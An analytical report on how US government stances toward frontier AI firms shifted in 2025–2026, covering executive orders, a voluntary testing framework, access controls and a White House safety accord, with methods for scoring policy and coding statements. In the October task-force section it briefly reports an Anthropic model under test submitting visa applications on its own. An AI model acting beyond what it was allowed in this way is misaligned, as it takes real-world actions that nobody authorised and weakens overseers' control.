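# How governments' stances on frontier AI shift under commercial and political pressure

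## What a government's stance on frontier AI consists of

Frontier AI firms develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments buy from these firms, regulate them and seek their investment. Since January 2025, several governments have changed their stance toward them within months, and sometimes within days. This report focuses on the United States under President Donald Trump and compares it with Britain, the European Union and Australia.

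In May 2026 Trump planned to sign an executive order (a president's directive to federal departments) on the security of advanced AI in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, and told reporters that America was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Manila Bulletin, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a version of the order without a ceremony. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw it as a fundamental shift away from a hands-off approach. Whether she was right depends on what counts as a stance and whose stance it was.

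### The firms, and what each side wants

"Frontier" has no single legal meaning. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Trump's June order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), goes by measured ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Outsiders can estimate whether a model meets California's threshold, but they can't check the federal one without a security clearance.

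The firms have published much of what they want. In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House proposals in five areas: voluntary partnership with the federal government in place of burdensome state laws, an export policy that spreads American AI abroad, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, new infrastructure, and faster adoption of AI by government. Just Security, a law and policy site, found similar themes across the submissions from companies and trade groups that year. The requests on energy are the most concrete. In October 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House science office for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, compared with the 51 he said the country had added in 2024. Lehane (2025) also asked for wider tax credits, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, and faster permits.

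The firms differ on rules, and their positions change. By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for more than voluntary partnership. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it proposed that the most capable models be required to undergo a federal evaluation before public release, by a body with no power to block them, and that national law then override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also opposes pre-emption (the overriding of state or local law by national law) unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework it proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic has its own interests in AI policy. It sells AI to governments, and on its policy page it also asks for much wider government use of AI, strict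 export controls on advanced chips and faster energy permits.

Governments want things from AI firms in return. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the June order's aims as stronger cyber defence, protected infrastructure and continued global leadership in AI. For the first two, officials need early access to models that only the firms hold. They also want growth, and the firms know it. Lehane's letter promised over $400 billion of investment in three years, and cited an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion spent on AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. OpenAI used this estimate to support its own request, but an official who hopes for the investment has a reason to listen even if he doubts the figure.

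### Three records

A government's stance is the position it takes towards frontier AI firms, as shown by what its officials say, buy and require. Their statements include speeches, posts, fact sheets and testimony. The procurement record covers what the government buys and what it refuses to buy. The rules are the statutes, orders and regulations that bind the firms, along with voluntary commitments, which firms make to a government and can break without legal penalty.

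The three records can disagree without anyone lying, because different people produce them, for different audiences and at different speeds. A president can reverse his position in a minute with a post, while a department may keep paying for years under a contract the previous administration signed. The records can therefore disagree for a while even after a real shift in stance. The purchase record can also reverse later, as it did when purchases grew after the US ban on Anthropic.

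The June order has already produced two such disagreements. The White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because that would be overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The law firm King & Spalding's briefing *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* compares that post with the order, which creates a process for government testing of unreleased models. The two are compatible only if voluntary testing does not count as oversight.

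The other, sharper disagreement concerns mandatory licensing. Many readers took the order's clause on it as a promise that there would be none. Yet in the same month, according to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the administration effectively restricted deployment of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful class of models, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the result a de facto licensing scheme. The clause only prevents that one section of the order from being read as authorising a licensing requirement. Officials can still look for authority elsewhere or simply ask firms to comply. Any request that a firm feels unable to refuse belongs in the record of rules, but a researcher who reads only published law will miss it.

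Some of that record is also not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not released it. The absence of a public record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

A government's statements are useful evidence of its stance, alongside its spending and laws, even though it can make them without acting on them. A statement often has the most exact date of the three, and it may be the only one that comes with a reason.

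### Support and constraint

Support means anything a government does that helps frontier AI firms, such as contracts, subsidies, market access or protection from other laws. Constraint means anything it does that limits them, such as tests before release, reporting duties, bans or penalties. The two are separate, and a government can increase both at once.

Trump's June order combined support for frontier AI developers with constraints on them. To support them, he told the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all potential customers, get access to AI security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. He also had the budget office look for grant money for developers of AI that finds software flaws. To constrain them, he asked for a framework through which firms would give the government access to their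 most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". (Many summaries count the 30 days back from public release, which can come later.) Firms face no penalty for refusing, so the constraint is weak on paper. Placing the order on a single scale from hostile to friendly would hide this combination and invite a pointless argument about which half showed the government's real stance.

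A measure can also constrain a firm that supports it. Compulsory evaluation would limit OpenAI even though OpenAI has asked for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that large technology companies have often turned existing regulation to their advantage. A measure that helps one part of the industry may not please the rest. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* lists the administration's approval of sophisticated AI chip sales to China among its friendly acts towards the sector. The approval helped chip sellers but went against the strict export controls that Anthropic wants. It is therefore safest to classify a measure by what it does to a named firm, and to ask separately who wanted it.

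### Who decides in the United States

The president commands the federal departments and can redirect them within a day, but his orders have limits. The June order depends on money that Congress has already granted, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A president also cannot repeal a state's law by order. Trump issued an order in December 2025 setting out a plan to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 he had to ask Congress for legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) summarises that request, a framework of more than two dozen recommendations.

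Which department oversees frontier AI matters because departments have different missions. Trump assigned the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the military, to decide which models count as frontier models. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI would have preferred the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body in the Commerce Department. Voluntary testing would work quite differently under the NSA, which operates mostly in secret, than under CAISI, which sets technical standards.

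Congress writes the statutes and controls the money. In September 2026 it was considering dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Positions do not always follow party lines. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers, which gives them power to investigate, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). But they do not take control until January 2027, and Trump can still veto any federal AI law (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape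 for AI*).

When somebody sues, courts can uphold or halt a president's action and settle questions that legislation has not addressed. Musicians, artists, publishers and others had brought at least 41 copyright suits against AI companies by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government, so judges may decide the copyright issue among OpenAI's five requests before Congress does.

Finally, the states have kept legislating in spite of Washington, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes. They are also divided internally. California's legislature passed a frontier AI bill stronger than the state's eventual law, SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened an expert group. He signed SB 53 after that group's report, and the California State Assembly's analysis called the law's approach "very light-touch". It still requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic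 risks, and all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days.

A claim that "the United States has turned against the AI firms" is incomplete unless it says which part of the government has done so. In June 2026, the president could be tightening policy toward the firms while members of Congress from both parties drafted legislation to give them relief from state law.

### Four things that look like a change of stance

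Suppose a government that opposed testing AI models before release now favours it. At least four different things could have happened, and the invented examples below show how they differ.

An official's belief changes when she comes to think something different about the world. For example, a minister might oppose testing until her cyber agency shows her a model breaking into a water company's controls. She then changes her mind because of what she has seen, without anyone offering her anything or threatening her.

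When incentives change, a politician may act differently without changing his beliefs. For example, a minister might privately favour tests for frontier AI models for years but keep quiet because a firm is about to build a data centre in his district. If the firm then builds elsewhere, he might announce his support the next week.

A government's stance can shift when its personnel change, even if no one changes their mind. For example, an election might replace a minister who opposed testing with one who has favoured it for ten years.

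The least substantive shift in a government's stance is a change in wording alone. For example, a ministry might rename its "voluntary reviews" "national security tests" while the same four people keep sending firms the same form.

These differences matter most for predicting what comes next. An official who changed position because of an incentive may change back when the incentive does, but one who learned something probably won't. New personnel stay until the next vote or dismissal. In practice, the kinds of change are hard to separate, because people readily believe what suits them and the public record seldom shows their motives. The coming change of control in Congress is plainly a change of personnel. Trump's June order is harder to classify. Cameron reports that the release of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the public, partly inspired the earlier draft.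 That is equally consistent with Trump having learned something about hacking or fearing blame for an attack.

### Channels of influence

Lobbying is paid work to persuade officials and legislators directly. Bloomberg Government found that outside lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in Washington in 2025. That total excludes companies' in-house lobbyists and includes some fees for other subjects.

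A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It also cannot take money from federal contractors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. AI companies and their leading figures gave over $180 million to super PACs and allied groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

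Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers public policy away from the public interest and towards its own. It need not involve corruption. Officials who know that they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this weakness. A match between a company's request and a policy is not enough to establish capture. For example, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* states that many recommendations in the administration's 2025 plan reflect the company's submission, but officials may have taken the company's advice or may already have agreed with it.

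### The order of work

The first step in explaining a shift is to date it, because a cause has to come before its effect. A donation made in September cannot explain an order signed in June. The second step is to check the change in each of the three records, actor by actor, which will reveal a change that is only in wording and often one that is only in personnel. The third is to list the possible causes, such as lobbying, campaign money, voters' opinions, security findings, hopes of growth and rivalry with China. It helps to finish the list before testing any of it, since people tend to stop looking once they find an explanation that fits. The last step is to work out what traces each cause would have left in meetings, drafts, dates and payments, and then look for them. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means testing explanations of a single event against detailed evidence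 about the steps that led to it.

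## Dating a shift from orders, laws and agreements

Presidential orders are the easiest government documents to date because each one is signed and dated. It is harder to tell what orders and agreements require, since an order about frontier AI firms may command only federal officials, and an agreement with the firms may bind nobody. Each entry in a policy record therefore needs the date, the official text, who has to do what, whether there is a penalty for refusing, and who could cancel the act.

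Most orders, laws and agreements have more than one date. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of orders and regulations, printed it on 16 December. The signing date is the one to use when asking what caused the order, because a meeting on 13 December, for example, could not have influenced it. Deadlines inside an order are weaker evidence because officials often miss them.

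Wording needs the same care. The Federal Register's website (2025) carries a notice that its web pages are not the official legal edition, and links to a PDF that is. In the official text, it helps to check the subject of every "shall". In the White House's text of the order of 2 June 2026, every "shall" that demands action applies to a federal official or committee. Under the framework, developers "would be able to" give the government access to their models, and this difference in wording settles most arguments about whether the order regulates them.

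### From the Biden order to the Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed his main AI order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its most demanding part used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. This reporting was mandatory, so Cameron's description of the Biden administration's push for safety as voluntary fits much of that push but not this requirement, which is the part to compare with anything Trump did in 2026.

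Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. People often give the date as 23 January, when he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The second order opens with a statement that it revokes existing AI policies, but later refers to Biden's order as already revoked. In it, Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". Where that would take time, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. It issued the replacements on 3 April, ten days late.

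This removed a duty from the firms and imposed none, which counts as support. Any later president could reverse it by signing an order, as Trump had just done to Biden's order after less than fifteen months.

The January order also gave the advisers 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan. The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July. The release date is therefore poor evidence about anything that happened in July, because Trump had set the deadline six months earlier. The plan's contents could change until the end, so lobbying in the spring could have shaped them.

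Arnold & Porter's law firm briefing *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the White House plan as a sweeping roadmap for winning what the administration calls the AI race. The plan's three parts cover faster innovation, new infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Its recommendations give agencies no new legal duties until an order, a rule or a budget turns them into instructions. One recommendation was that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The idea of government testing was therefore already in Trump's policy more than ten months before the June order.

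Trump signed three orders on the day of the plan's release. One sped up permits for data centres. Another set up "a coordinated national effort to support the American AI industry" by promoting packages of American AI technology abroad (White House, 2025). The third, on what Trump called "woke AI", required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These standards bound only firms that wanted to sell language models to the government, so the order was a small constraint, imposed at a time that many people remember as entirely hands-off.

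### State laws and the bills that Congress did not pass

Trump's order against state AI laws followed two failures in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the senator who had championed the measure, voted to remove it after a compromise with a colleague collapsed. Supporters tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill, and failed.

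On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The order bound those departments, but all state laws remained in force unless a court or Congress overrode them.

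The law firm Pillsbury notes that, after the order, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The order had told the department to take this kind of action, so the link between the two doesn't rest on timing alone. A lawsuit is also better evidence of a stance than another speech would be, because its filings are dated.

Congress did not act on Trump's March 2026 request for a law to override the states. The bipartisan draft by Obernolte and Trahan came out in the same week as the June order. Pillsbury calls it a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse by the end of September. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had overtaken the proposals of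 an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Trump was still opposing federal legislation. Given his March request, he was presumably objecting to new duties on the firms.

A failed bill should score zero in a record of policy, but the votes on it show where members stood on a given date, although Cruz's vote is a reason to read them with caution. Inaction also has effects. California's SB 53 still applies to the largest developers because Congress did not pass pre-emption. Congress also passed no federal safety law, so almost everything Washington did about frontier AI in 2026 rested on presidential orders, private requests and promises.

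### The June order and the place of the Commerce Department

The order of 2 June 2026, which trackers list as White House order 14409, set two deadlines. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. A group of departments had 60 days to develop the classified tests of hacking ability and design the voluntary framework for early access to models. Trump also told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order relies on existing statutes and created no new crime, but "anyone" could include a frontier AI firm.

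Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as voluntary in form, but pointed to the institutions it builds, namely NSA benchmarks and a government-managed review period. Once a department has staff, secure computers and a routine for testing unreleased models, a later president or Congress could quickly make the tests compulsory. That is a reason to watch the order closely, but not to score the tests as already compulsory.

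The order also shows how to read a reporting line, the chain of officials through which a body's advice reaches the president. The order does not name CAISI, the government's civilian model testing centre, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. CAISI is therefore two steps below an official whom the lead departments need only consult.

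BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with the May draft. The draft sought advice directly from the director of NIST, while the signed order routes it through the Commerce Secretary. This change gives a cabinet member the chance to shape his own experts' advice or hold it back. The order shows only who is entitled to give advice, so meeting records and emails would be needed to find out whether he has done either.

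### Access lists and a framework without a published text

The next two entries are much less certain, because the government has published neither. Before July 2026, Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration now decided who got access to new models from both firms, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and the White House maintained that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

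Part of this was already in Trump's June order, which asked for a framework in which developers would "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The government can move from collaborating on a list to approving it without writing a new rule, particularly when it has recently asked the same firms to hold models back. If CNBC's sources are right, this was the strongest constraint on frontier AI firms in the administration's general AI policy between January 2025 and December 2026. The evidence for it is also the weakest, because it rests on two anonymous sources and was officially denied. A sensible entry gives 17 July as the date of the report, leaves the start date open and records the dispute.

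The testing framework is easier to date, but even less of its content is public. It was due on 1 August, sixty days after 2 June, and the White House announced that it had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. On 4 August officials met the large technology companies. A day later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one detail, that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models, which anyone can download and run. If the final text keeps that exemption, most of the burden falls on firms that keep their best models closed, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

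The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the rest of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that Trump is regulating AI in secret while denouncing regulation in public. He may be right, but the secrecy does not prove it, because the framework could be strict or nearly empty and officials might have reasons to hide it in either case.

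### The September promise and its December dates

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page agreement with Trump at the White House. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

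The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of each company's board would receive reports from all three layers and make sure that problems were fixed. According to the agreement, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now the agreement creates no legal duty, as Mascellino notes, and Duball found no announced means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". In practice, any signatory could abandon it and face at most bad publicity and the president's anger, though that anger might seriously worry a firm that depends on federal contracts.

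In October the White House's new AI task force went further, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says the trigger was an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, and calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the firms. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's answers are therefore due in mid-February 2027.

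The September promise had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI (Elon Musk runs both). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies "will aim to" have one meet by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a company could hire one on 31 December and keep its promise without the public ever seeing an audit.

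Dates still make the promise easier to test. Nobody could have shown until 3 December that a signatory had broken it, but from 1 January 2027 anyone can ask each company to name its auditor.

### Scoring the record

The table below scores the main acts for support and constraint, each from 0 to 3. The scores are illustrative and show how a verdict depends on its assumptions. Another careful reader could change several of them by a point.

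A support score of 1 means limited or uncertain help; 2 means the president removed a duty or told agencies to deliver real help; and 3 means money, market access or protection that firms can rely on in law. A constraint score of 1 means a voluntary commitment or a condition with narrow reach; 2 means a demand that affects who may use a firm's main models; and 3 means an industry-wide legal duty with penalties, or a power to block releases. The last column scores purely voluntary measures as zero. The table leaves out contracts and bans on single suppliers because they belong to the procurement record.

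| Date | Act | What it requires, and of whom | Does it bind the firms? | Who can undo it | Support | Constraint | Constraint if voluntary = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 23 January 2025 | Revocation of Biden's order, and the clean-up order | Agencies must suspend, revise or rescind actions that obstruct the new policy | No | Any president | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Recommends steps to agencies, including joint testing with firms | No | The president | 2 | 1 | 0 |
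| 23 July 2025 | Export order | Agencies must promote American AI abroad | No | Any president | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 July 2025 | Order on "woke AI" | Agencies must buy only language models that meet its standards | Only if they sell to the government | Any president | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Justice Department must challenge state laws; Commerce must list them | No | Any president | 2 | 0 | 0 |
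| 2 June 2026 | Order on advanced AI and security | Departments must build tests and design a voluntary framework | No | Any president | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reported 17 July 2026 | Control over access to new models | Anthropic and OpenAI need approval for their early users | Disputed | The White House | 0 | 2 | 0 or 2 |
| By 1 August 2026 | Testing framework | Unpublished | No, according to the White House | The White House | 0 | 1 | 0 |
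| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment | Six companies promise controls, audits and board oversight | No | Any signatory, for itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reported 13 October 2026 | Task force instruction | AI companies must report and fix rogue behaviour | Unclear | The White House | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 December 2026 | Deadlines for the Joint Commitment | The six promise to act by 31 December and 31 January | No | Any signatory, for itself | 0 | 1 | 0 |

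No row in the table scores a 3. The most valuable support, such as lasting protection from state laws, would require a statute, as would a general duty with penalties. Congress passed neither, so the White House could on its own reverse nearly every action listed.

Some of the scores are debatable. A reader who thinks the Joint Commitment mainly held off legislation would give it at least 1 for support. The October instruction gets a point in the last column because it is a government demand rather than a company's promise, but that score should drop to zero if firms can safely ignore it.

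### Was mid-2026 a U-turn?

Many accounts of mid-2026 describe a reversal. Cameron saw a fundamental shift in the June order, and Constantin wrote in July that the administration was dictating who could use the newest models. The raw totals seem consistent with a reversal. The five acts of 2025 total 8 for support and 2 for constraint, while the six acts of 2026 total 1 for support and 7 for constraint.

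If voluntary measures count as zero, the 2025 total for constraint falls to 1. The 2026 total falls to 3 if CNBC's sources are right about access to models, and to 1 if the White House is right. If the White House is right, constraint did not rise between the two years, and the mild rules on "woke AI" bound firms more than the June order did. Under this count, a claim of a historic reversal in American policy depends largely on CNBC's two anonymous sources.

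Scoring all voluntary measures as zero is too harsh. A request carries some weight when the government making it is a customer of the firm and has recently asked it to delay a product, even if the text repeatedly calls the request voluntary. The raw totals also count some measures twice, since the August framework carries out the June order and the December dates carry out the September promise. Merging those pairs lowers the 2026 total for constraint from 7 to 5.

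Most of the apparent drop in support arises because the table records only new acts, while old acts stay in force until someone cancels them. None of the 2026 acts in the table repeals the export order, the order against state laws or the Action Plan. In the text of his June order, Trump still boasted of "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. He also did not restore the duty to report training runs and test results, which he had revoked in January 2025. A reversal would have required him either to withdraw support or to restore constraints he had removed.

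The administration's interest in testing also predated the June order. Its Action Plan had recommended tests the year before, and the order took that policy further by telling departments to build them. Ropes & Gray call the order the administration's first direct engagement with the evaluation of frontier models before release, which fits this history if "direct" means ordering tests rather than recommending them.

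The published record therefore shows an administration that kept supporting the firms and added constraints that were weak on paper, which is not a U-turn. A larger change may have come in June and July, when officials apparently began to influence which models the firms released and to whom, but it happened almost entirely outside published law. By the end of September the tone had changed again. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

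### Common errors

The most common mistake is to treat a draft as policy. The May draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, according to BGR Group, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May, and the order he signed twelve days later allowed 30 days, which PBS reported was shorter than some in the industry had expected. A timeline based on the draft would have included a 90-day period that never took effect. Drafts are still useful, because comparing them with the final text shows what somebody managed to change.

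Bills cause the same problem, especially after one chamber has passed them. For nearly six weeks in 2025, news outlets could truthfully report that the House had voted to block state AI laws, although no state had lost any power.

Press releases are misleading in a subtler way. In its fact sheet on the June order, the White House said Trump was directing agencies to put the defence of government computers first, but the order gave them 30 days to begin. To date the change itself, a researcher needs the directives that the agencies issued afterwards, if they issued any. The fact sheet should be recorded as a statement, since it is good evidence of how the White House wanted people to see the order.

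Database labels need checking. Digital Policy Alert labels the June order a "testing requirement" in *President signed Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The editors may only mean that the order concerns tests, but anyone who uses the database to count requirements by country will count one for the United States that no developer has to meet.

Secondary reports can also misquote the text. Duball quotes the September agreement as committing companies to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways". Mascellino has "unintended", which must be what was meant. The error could be a reporter's or in the agreement itself, and can be traced by reading the pages that Trump posted on Truth Social, his social network.

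Inconsistent names are a growing problem for keyword searches. A researcher who finds the Joint Commitment in one article and the Accord in another may record one agreement twice. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A search for only the older term will find fewer and fewer federal documents from October 2026 onwards, which could make a government still working on AI appear to have lost interest.

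## Comparing what officials said before and after

In February 2024 Trump, then a candidate, said of AI, "It is so scary." In September 2026 he called fears of AI a hoax. The two remarks concern different dangers, so they are not necessarily a reversal. In the earlier interview he was worried about faked pictures and voices in an election year, according to The Hill's *Trump: AI 'maybe the most dangerous thing out there'*. The Washington Times (2024) reports that he also complained that somebody had made him appear to give a speech about their product. In 2026 he was talking about robots taking over the world.

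### Making two statements comparable

These comparisons are more reliable if the researcher writes down the question before looking for quotations. The question should be narrow enough that a yes one year and a no the next contradict each other, such as "Should the government test models before their release?" A question like "Is AI dangerous?" is too broad to show a change. Both answers must also come from the same person.

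Finding the original words also helps, because posts attributed to officials can be fake. Lead Stories' *Trump's Truth Social Account Did Not Make Post About API Service* (2026) examined an image of a post in which Trump's account appeared to announce that its "API service" was unavailable, implying that software wrote his messages. The image was fake. It lacked the timestamp and like count that real posts carry, and the fact-checkers found no news reports of such a post.

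A genuine quotation can also mislead when taken out of context. On 4 September 2025 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House. GovInfo, the federal government's document archive, records that he spoke at 7:08 p.m. in the State Dining Room. In the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project, he tells Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that it is "great to have you", and his adviser David Sacks credits him with a boom in AI. Hosts usually compliment their guests, and advisers compliment presidents, so these remarks are almost useless as evidence of policy, though a rebuke to Zuckerberg would have been worth recording.

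A remark that loses an official votes, donors or allies is better evidence of what they think than one that pleases the whole audience, because the official had a reason not to make it.

Whether an official will risk displeasing listeners also helps to distinguish a change of view from a change of audience. Suppose a senator attacks AI firms at a union hall in March and praises them at an investors' conference in June. She may have changed her mind, or she may be telling each crowd what it wants to hear. Her next speech at a union hall is the one to check. If she praises the firms there too, her public position has moved, whatever she privately believes.

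### Coding statements by hand and by machine

Close reading is practical for a dozen remarks by one official. To follow all 535 members of Congress over two years, researchers sort texts into categories, a process called coding, and count the results. People who code by hand start from a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for hard cases. At least two coders then read each text independently, ideally without knowing who said it or when. A coder who knows that a remark came after a large donation may judge it warmer than its wording supports.

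Programs can do the same work faster. The simplest count words from a list. Others learn from examples people have already coded, or place speakers along a line by how often they use particular words. Researchers now often give a large language model the codebook and have it assign labels.

Roll Call (2025) keeps an archive of Trump's speeches with machine-generated topic scores, based on the categories of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international scheme for sorting policy by subject. The topics listed for his remarks at an Apple investment announcement in August 2025 include civil rights. That label may have some basis, since Trump opened with another subject before he got to Apple, but a researcher looking for technology policy would not expect it. A topic label also gives only the subject of a speech, so it would be the same whether Trump praised AI firms or threatened them.

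To check coders, researchers measure how often they agree, and then correct for luck. The usual measure for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each used each label. Suppose two people sort 100 statements into "for regulation" and "against regulation". Each labels 90 of them "against regulation", and they agree on 86 statements. By chance they would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, which is poor despite the 86% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also handles more than two coders and missing labels. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat results down to about 0.67 as tentative.

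Automated coding has to pass the same test, using texts that people have coded and that were not used to develop the system. Language models pose an extra problem because the firms under study make them. Anyone who uses Anthropic's model to code remarks about Anthropic should at least repeat the coding with a competitor's model.

The fact-checking site PolitiFact uses a cruder scale to rate whether a single politician has changed position: No Flip, Half Flip or Full Flop. Its simplicity makes it useful, as long as the statements being compared address the same question.

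### Trump and cryptocurrency

Trump's reversal on cryptocurrency is a good comparison for the AI cases because the record is long and the question hardly changed. In July 2019, as president, he tweeted that he was "not a fan" of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, and that their value was "based on thin air". In June 2021 he told Fox Business that bitcoin seemed like a scam and that he disliked it because it competed with the dollar. He had no crypto audience to please on either occasion.

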